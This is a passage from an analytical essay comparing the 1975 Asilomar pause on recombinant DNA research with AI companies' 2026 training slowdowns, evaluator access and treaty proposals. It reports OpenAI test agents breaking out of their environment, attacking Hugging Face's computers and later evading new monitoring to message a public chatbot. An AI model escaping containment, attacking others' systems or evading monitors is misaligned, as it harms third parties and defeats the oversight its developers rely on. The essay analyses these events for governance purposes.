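OpenAI's official response, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI accepted the argument but placed the need for action in the future, although it was about to stop some of its training for a more immediate reason.

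### OpenAI stops twice

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment, and some of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules.

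Reports differ on what OpenAI paused. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a two-week pause in "model testing". Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success, for the latest models it planned to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. The second account is probably better, since OpenAI was still running tests.

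OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked when the slowdown had begun. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) puts the start in late July. If so, the two-week pause was over, or nearly over, by the time the public heard about it. People outside OpenAI had no chance to watch for breaches, as colleagues could after the 1974 letter, which appeared before most of the experiments it covered.

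Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that this made some readers suspicious. They wondered what evidence would show that OpenAI had finished its security work, or whether the announcement was marketing. Others thought "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. The company was also under commercial pressure, because investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

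Some details make it harder to dismiss the pause as publicity. OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as whatever was being monitored, which is a lot for a company already short of computing power. Altman also warned that the pause would delay some later releases, though not the next ones. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, so customers would have noticed no slowdown.

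On 20 September an agent under test got past the new controls and sent messages to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and stopped again. Micah Carroll, who works on such risks at the company, said it had stopped all use of its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems further. The company said that before resuming training it would confirm that it had closed the gap and then have testers attack the system again. This condition was more definite than anything the influenza researchers had offered in 2012, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met it.

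### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published his essay the same month, arguing that Anthropic and its rivals had to slow down, for two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He wrote that Anthropic had experienced similar but milder incidents, and that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

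He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

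Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and he thought it would make any promise to slow down verifiable. He noted that some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

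Leaders at OpenAI were taking similar positions. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff the company might slow down with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult. In a Fortune interview, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, had to determine the pace.

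Altman's public reply to the calls for pacing was friendly but had a different emphasis. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he supported independent auditors and shared standards and agreed that pacing did not mean stopping. He also warned against letting a few organisations control the most powerful AI. His warning raises a difficulty with the second step, because common limits written only by the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers.

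### Outside evaluators and what they can publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. But evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wrote that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

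It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that access was not enough without expertise and tests that others could repeat. By then Anthropic and other companies had signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

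Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would not be able to silence the six independent evaluators it was hosting. Three reviews that METR published over the next three weeks show how far this was true.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could delete any passage or veto publication. Anthropic asked for small wording changes but deleted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

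The two reviews of 5 November followed the new terms. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could therefore contradict the company publicly on an important point.

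The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

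Anthropic had a veto in October and did not use it, perhaps because a short review of one document contained little worth hiding. In November the evaluators knew far more but could publish a smaller share of it. The company's reason for the deletions is a good one if speeding up competitors is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot examine. By contrast, when the NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, anyone could look up the arguments in a public library.

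### Anthropic delays its next model

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had itself delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) copied the passage into *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the security around the finished model and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

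He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. He hopes a law will eventually require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the pace of AI progress in general. His proposals would allow the government to block a dangerous model's training or its use inside the company, as well as its release.

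Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage.

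The requests and delays since 2023 differ most in who had to agree to them:

| | What stops? | For how long? | Who has to agree? | What would end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Every laboratory, or else governments | The date; laboratories would meanwhile write shared safety rules |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No date | Governments | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
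| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | OpenAI | OpenAI's own checks on its research environments |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and use of its most capable models | No date | OpenAI | Proof that the gap is closed, and further attacks by testers |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Better security and alignment, in Anthropic's judgement |

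The two requests were the most demanding, but they had no visible effect on the laboratories. Each of the three delays happened because a single company could order it, and each covered only that company's work.

### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

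The group got this figure by using its own computer model of AI development to simulate a six-week delay to one pretraining run while the rest of the company's research continued. The scientists and their existing AI models would presumably keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the delayed run could use them, making up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the computer model slightly understates the delay. The result also depends on many assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and nobody has been able to test these for the most advanced systems. Whatever the exact figure, postponing one stage of one model's training is a small interruption if everything else continues.

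Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers even if the long-term course of the technology hardly changes. The delay also had purposes other than postponing dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the time to make its next model harder to steal, that gain will not appear in the forecast.

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic maintains it as AI takes over more of the research. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. That assumes companies start in January 2027 and apply the wait to every improved model.

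Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the short wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. They explain that researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. They also compare their results with Amodei's September essay, in which he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", far longer than either delay.

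The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only sensible thing was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until people can better understand and monitor AI. In principle, everyone could compute the same number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would be good but that other proposals would be better, partly because companies could cheat.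 For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but might still be extremely capable. Pachocki had pointed out that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining.

### China, self-interest and compliance

Amodei's main argument against a full pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. This is a problem for his own plan, because the extra year or two he would like to gain is longer than his estimate of the lead. If American companies slowed down by that much, they would be overtaken unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

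Chinese companies might slow down to some extent without any agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that these companies learn from American ones by training their models on the output of American models and by stealing methods. If the leading American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. This argument is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but it weakens as they catch up. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

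Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risk very small and seems to expect this to take less time. Much of their disagreement about China therefore comes from how hard they think it is to make AI safe. The companies might fit one year of extra work largely within the American lead, but not ten. The American and Chinese governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but commits neither of them to slowing down.

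Company self-interest is hard to rule out in any of these cases. One reader on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was about to move on to later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would be part of the normal cycle. Another replied that an insider would probably expose the trick. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that suit it. He also writes openly that responsible practices help the company recruit, and he hopes competitors will copy them for the same reason, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that other companies copy that too.

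An action can serve a company's interests and still be useful, as the laboratory rules at Asilomar were. Whether an outsider could tell a real delay from a false one matters more in practice. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to tell than anyone was during OpenAI's first pause. But Anthropic could remove the details from their report, since a training run's schedule would interest a competitor.

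Hardly anyone involved expects other companies to slow down much unless their rivals do. The employees wrote this in July, Altman reportedly told his staff that agreement might be difficult, and Amodei thinks some agreements would need the government's help. This is the main reason the debate has moved towards legislation. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter in most areas. Lotz reported on 30 November that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington, where the balance of power was about to change. Anthropic's delay is due to end in January, at about the time the new Congress meets.

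## What writers have concluded from Asilomar for governing AI

Eleven years before OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own training, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wanted to know whether people had ever dealt with a new technology's dangers in good time. The institute worked on risks from AI far more capable than any that then existed, and people could reasonably doubt that such early work would achieve much. Its researcher Katja Grace discussed the question with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and chose six features that made the work look unpromising. If the biologists' effort in the 1970s had shared those features and still succeeded, people working on AI risk would have some reason for hope.

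Grace interviewed Berger, two of Asilomar's organisers (Paul Berg and David Baltimore), and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who did not attend but entered the field at about that time. Otherwise she relied mainly on participants' essays and on Sheldon Krimsky's history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Her notes, many of them long quotations, fill more than half of the 67 pages, so readers can check most of her claims. The notes also show that much of the account depends on what the organisers remembered forty years later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cautioned that nobody had independently vetted the conclusions. Grace also makes small errors, such as putting a year and a half between the two Asilomar meetings, which were two years apart.

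### Six features, in 1975 and since

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | AI, as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | New organisms, though known diseases and introduced species offered some precedent | Greater; fears included total unemployment and government by non-humans |
| Concern among leading scientists | High, but disputed | Mixed; AI researchers rarely led the effort |
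| Complexity of the prediction | High; people speculated across several disciplines | Similar |
| Usefulness of the response if the danger was unreal | Low, except for better laboratory safety | Varied; some basic research would be valuable anyway |
| Feedback on whether precautions work | Poor; nobody could recall an escaped organism | Similarly poor |
| Action fifteen or more years ahead | None; the worrying experiments were already possible | Most of the work |

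Grace thought the cases were fairly alike except in how worried leading scientists were and how far away the danger was. AI has since changed in both respects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, her institute's 2025 draft treaty, cites a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. By the summer of 2026 the chief scientists of several AI companies had signed a call for ways to slow down. That July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers. The worst outcomes are still predictions, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects that agents could do far more serious damage within a year.

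Feedback has also improved a little. Grace wanted a quantity that people could track before a disaster, as they track carbon dioxide in climate policy. AI companies can now count incidents and see whether their precautions work. OpenAI tightened its controls after the July attack, and in September an agent got past them. The company learned something from that failure, but nobody knows how well small failures predict large ones.

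These changes make recombinant DNA a closer parallel to AI than it was in 2015. It is still not the kind of example Grace was originally looking for, because the biologists had not prepared years ahead either.

### Would the precautions have worked?

Grace's verdict on the meeting is mixed. It cannot have averted much, because the dangers its organisers hoped to avert "appear to have been close to non-existent". She does not fault the scientists who urged caution, since people can reasonably prepare for a disaster they think unlikely. Scientists still disagreed in 2015 about whether their predecessors should have known better. Grace gives these later opinions little weight, because biologists had learned many facts since 1975 but had not obviously become better at reasoning about the unknown.

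She then asked what would have happened if the danger had been real. In one version, the scientists know only what they knew in 1975, but some of the organisms are dangerous. The Asilomar rules would have helped somewhat, though the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than people believed. How much they would have helped depends on the harm. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve that rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

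The example assumes that escapes are frequent. If one were likely only once a century, halving the rate would delay it by another century, which is well worth doing. Similarly, controls that halve the number of break-ins by AI agents are clearly useful while people can repair the damage. Their value against an irreversible loss of control depends on how often the controls would otherwise fail, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

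In the other version, the experiments look much more dangerous to the scientists at the meeting. They could have moved some experiments to a higher level of containment, but not those already at the top level. Grace was unsure whether they would have halted a large part of their field without strong evidence. Many wanted above all to keep regulators out, and a significant minority thought nobody should ever restrain science. People also tended to worry about everyone's experiments except their own. Even Robert Pollack, whose telephone call had started the argument in 1971, thought he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own research.

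Two of the inventors of recombinant DNA technology remembered the meeting bitterly. Herbert Boyer called it "a nightmare", and Stanley Cohen said people with contrary opinions were afraid to speak. If Cohen was right, the lopsided vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, although he himself openly voted against the statement.

Grace found that the new rules helped, because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes safely and now had to. But Baltimore told her that the attention to engineered organisms had probably reduced concern about natural ones, which he still considered more likely to make effective weapons.

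### Eleven factors

Grace lists eleven factors that participants and historians thought had shaped the outcome. The NIH's control of grants, the risk of lawsuits and the threat of legislation put pressure on the scientists. The organisers helped by letting journalists in, keeping to scientific questions and spending much of the time on new research. The rest were circumstances. The field was small, companies had barely entered it, and the 1973 meeting had already aroused concern. Campuses were full of protest about the Vietnam War and the uses of science, and *The Andromeda Strain*, a 1971 film about a deadly microbe, had frightened the public.

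These are opinions about a single event, and nobody can test whether it would have turned out differently without the lawyers or the film. Some of the factors also had opposing effects. The near absence of companies may have helped the scientists agree on restrictions, but Berg told Grace that the later prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research.

AI developers in 2026 face the threat of legislation, and there are many frightening films about AI. But their field is large and under commercial pressure, and no public agency funds most of it. The British astronomer Martin Rees already suspected in 2015 that fiercer competition would make a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's harder to reach.

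### The clean safety record

People who think AI could follow the biologists' example point out that in 1974 and 1975 a field stopped, sorted its experiments by risk and started again. Abiri (2025), a law professor, uses the episode in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to argue against the belief that countries must drop their safety rules to win a race in AI. Some opponents of regulation say researchers can learn to make AI safe only by working with the most advanced models, so restrictions would hold back safety research too. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to such models and still struggle with their deceptive behaviour, and that required tests and gradual release would give them better opportunities to study it. He adds that the biologists' pause and graded containment allowed decades of research "without a single documented public health incident".

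If Grace is right that the danger was close to nil, the absence of harm cannot show that the rules prevented any. NIH-published slides on a 2017 workshop include the lines "Nothing bad happened. Was Watson right?" and list three explanations: universities with NIH money had built oversight into their routines, researchers had behaved responsibly, and natural selection "took care of the rest". Natural selection was probably the main reason, since there was still no harm after the NIH relaxed its rules in 1979.

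Natural selection works against bacteria weakened by foreign genes, but AI developers cannot count on similar help, because companies keep the models that perform best and discard the rest. A model that escapes from a laboratory may therefore be more capable than anything already outside it.

The evidence better supports Abiri's narrower point that research can flourish under restrictions. Biologists cloned the insulin gene in 1977, while the first strict NIH guidelines were in force. But those guidelines lasted only thirty months, and much of the research he has in mind came after the NIH had relaxed them. In *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, a student writing in the Harvard International Review similarly concludes that oversight and innovation are compatible, and prefers "speed bumps" to a complete pause on AI.

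### A treaty with graded limits

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues rely less heavily on Asilomar, citing it only as evidence that scientists may voluntarily give up some experiments when they are unsure they can contain a new threat. Otherwise they would rely on governments. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and inspected AI chips to make sure nobody was cheating.

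Their limits resemble the levels of containment at Asilomar, except that they sort training runs by size. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetical step:

- Developers could train models with up to 10²² operations without asking anybody.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train a model at all.

Scher and colleagues set a low upper limit on computing because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times that limit.

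A fixed limit would also go out of date. Better methods have been cutting the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need permission. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on better training methods as well as training itself. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative.

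The biologists had an easier time because their rules could loosen as they learned more. Under the treaty, a limit on computing would have to tighten every year that research continued, just to remain equally effective. The halt might end once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

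### Five differences

In an undated comment on an online forum, Josh Thorsteinson explains why he doubts that a voluntary AI moratorium would work, though he thinks it may be worth trying. He gives five differences from the biologists' pause:

1. Molecular biologists were few and mostly in the United States, while AI researchers are numerous and work all over the world.
2. The biologists' pause did not stop the Soviet Union's secret weapons research.
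3. It lasted only months, and the scientists expected to resume, whereas a useful AI pause would be much longer and probably have no set end.
4. AI companies had already ignored the call for a six-month pause in 2023.
5. The incentives to build transformative AI are far greater than those for recombinant DNA research.

The number of people involved may matter less than he suggests. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, of whom probably only hundreds were critical to the most advanced models. A handful of chief executives can stop most of that work, and two of them stopped some of it in 2026. Those delays also weaken the argument from 2023, though each covered only one company, and neither company could make its competitors wait.

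The Soviet example is more worrying for AI than it was for biology, because a country that kept training AI models through a moratorium might gain a large advantage, while a secret laboratory that kept splicing genes for seven months gained little.

The length of the pause is the hardest of these problems. People will wait a few months for safety rules even if they think the danger is exaggerated, but they are much less likely to wait for years when they have competitors abroad and no date for resuming work.

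### The collective action problem

Each developer might prefer that everybody stopped, but none wants to stop alone. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he is building AI because he believes others would build it without him. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

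*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) offers a more hopeful argument, based on a formal model of states' self-interest. If losing control of superintelligence would do enough harm relative to the other quantities in the model, a moratorium is the best choice even for a selfish state, because a government gains little from winning the race if it expects superintelligence to destroy it. It would still want to know that its rivals had stopped.

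The evidence that governments are approaching this point is weak. The paper cites American polls from 2023, in which about 60 per cent of respondents supported a six-month pause, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit that year. A government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration of concern, so better evidence would be a government forgoing something valuable, such as a large training run, because it feared the result.

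### Acting before the money arrives

Matthew Cobb thinks people should debate a technology before companies commercialise it, and that it is already too late to do that with AI. He argues that little can now be done until the harm becomes overwhelming, and that the continuing strength of the fossil fuel industry suggests even overwhelming harm may not be enough. He does not think any technology is inevitable, because every technology depends on someone deciding to pay for it.

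The history of AI partly supports him, since companies slowed down only in 2026, after the dangers had become much harder to ignore. But researchers who met earlier, in 2009, 2015 and 2017, did not ask anyone to stop anything. Most of those at the 2009 meeting thought the extreme dangers unlikely. Before there is money in a technology, there is often little evidence of danger, and people who want restrictions have trouble persuading anyone. The scientists who warned about mirror life avoided this problem because they could point to how immune systems work before anybody had built a mirror organism.

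Commercial interests do not always prevent regulation. Biotechnology companies in Massachusetts accepted inspections and fees because they wanted settled rules, and this was easier because the rules let them sell their products. An AI company might welcome safety audits because it also wants settled rules, but still fight a limit on how capable its next model could be.

### The democratic critique

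In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise AI researchers for copying Asilomar's closed process when they wrote their 23 principles there in 2017. Guests came by invitation. The organisers published the talks and principles afterwards, but the public could not shape the agenda. Prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, were absent.

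Blue and Hogan argue that the process served to keep the public out, strengthen the industry's control of its own regulation, and promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority. They think talk of superintelligence drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, including surveillance, discrimination and bad working conditions. They also find the principles vague. For example, one calls for "healthy" exchanges between researchers and policymakers without defining "healthy".

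Blue and Hogan think the 2017 AI meeting was worse than the original in one respect, because many of those who shaped it had money in AI, whereas most participants in 1975 worked for publicly funded institutions. They quote Berg's warning from 2008 that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Some of the original organisers had reached a similar conclusion by 2000, when Alexander Capron held a workshop on Asilomar's legacy. Participants agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had become too polarised and commercial conflicts of interest too strong.

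The complaint about distant dangers has held up less well than the complaint about the process. The 2017 principles called for strict controls on AI systems that could improve themselves, and by 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Blue and Hogan also fault the biologists for keeping to laboratory safety and the AI researchers for straying into speculation. Both objections make sense if what matters is who chose the subject, but an organiser cannot use them to decide which subjects to include.

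Sundaram (2023) defends self-governance as one of many ways to make technology safer, and warns that ignoring such methods would leave people with fewer defences against catastrophe. Blue and Hogan could accept that and still object to experts deciding which dangers count. A stronger reply is that the most experienced people are often the first to see a danger, as Pollack was in 1971, and that telephoning a colleague is quicker than arranging a public meeting. That justifies letting experts raise the alarm and perhaps call a short pause, but not letting them decide what everyone else must accept afterwards.

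The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 meeting, came somewhat closer to its critics' position in 2025, when it made public support a condition for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence. But the public was no more involved in drafting that condition than in writing the principles. Blue and Hogan themselves warn that consultation can become a substitute for political power. Cambridge avoided this in 1976 by giving its residents' board a definite question and then turning the board's answer into law.

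### 1974 and 2026 compared

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, late 2026 | Could policy change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field size | Small; the leaders knew one another | Thousands of specialists in rival companies and countries | Hardly |
| Funding | A few public agencies | Mostly private companies | Partly, through other conditions |
| Commercial stakes | Low; one patent application, which few people knew about | Very high; a delay can cost a company its customers | Partly |
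| Agreement on which work is dangerous | Two types of experiment that any biologist could recognise | No common limit; proposals use computing power, test results or waiting periods | Yes, at least in law |
| Means of checking | None formal; colleagues' knowledge, publication and control of materials | Outside evaluators at some companies; no international inspections | Yes |
| Openness | A published appeal and published results | Secret methods; companies can remove details from evaluators' reports | Yes, within limits |
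| What would end a pause | A meeting seven months later, and safety rules | Usually the company's own judgement | Yes |

Governments cannot make AI a small academic field again, but they can find substitutes for some of what made the 1974 pause work. One thing that helped then was that the NIH could attach conditions to its grants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would attach conditions to AI chips, which countries could buy only if they joined the agreement and accepted monitoring. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Those firms have some of the power that Cohen and Boyer had when they controlled the plasmid and the enzyme.

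*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) gives a general reason to regulate at such points. Nuclear treaties restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry, so governments can control a dangerous step without censoring knowledge. A large training run is probably the nearest equivalent in AI. The paper also concludes that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to constrain motivated actors. The biologists of 1974 and the journal editors of 1940 are counterexamples, unless "motivated" means only people determined to break the rules. He Jiankui was one of those people, and any lasting limit on AI would have to deal with others like him.

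Policy could make the largest difference in checking AI developers, and on-site inspection is already routine in some other industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site. METR's evaluators have a similar position at Anthropic, but only because the company invited them. A law could require every leading developer to admit inspectors, and let a public agency, instead of the company, decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

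The task has become harder since the draft treaty appeared. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously able to advance AI research much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. If Amodei is right about the summer of 2026, inspectors would now also have to monitor how companies use their existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much more difficult.

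A legislature could draw a line between permitted and forbidden work even while experts disagree about the danger, as the NIH did in 1976. It would need a quick way to change that line, because better training methods would soon make it too loose. The law could also name in advance who decides when a pause ends and what evidence they need. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far kept that decision for themselves.
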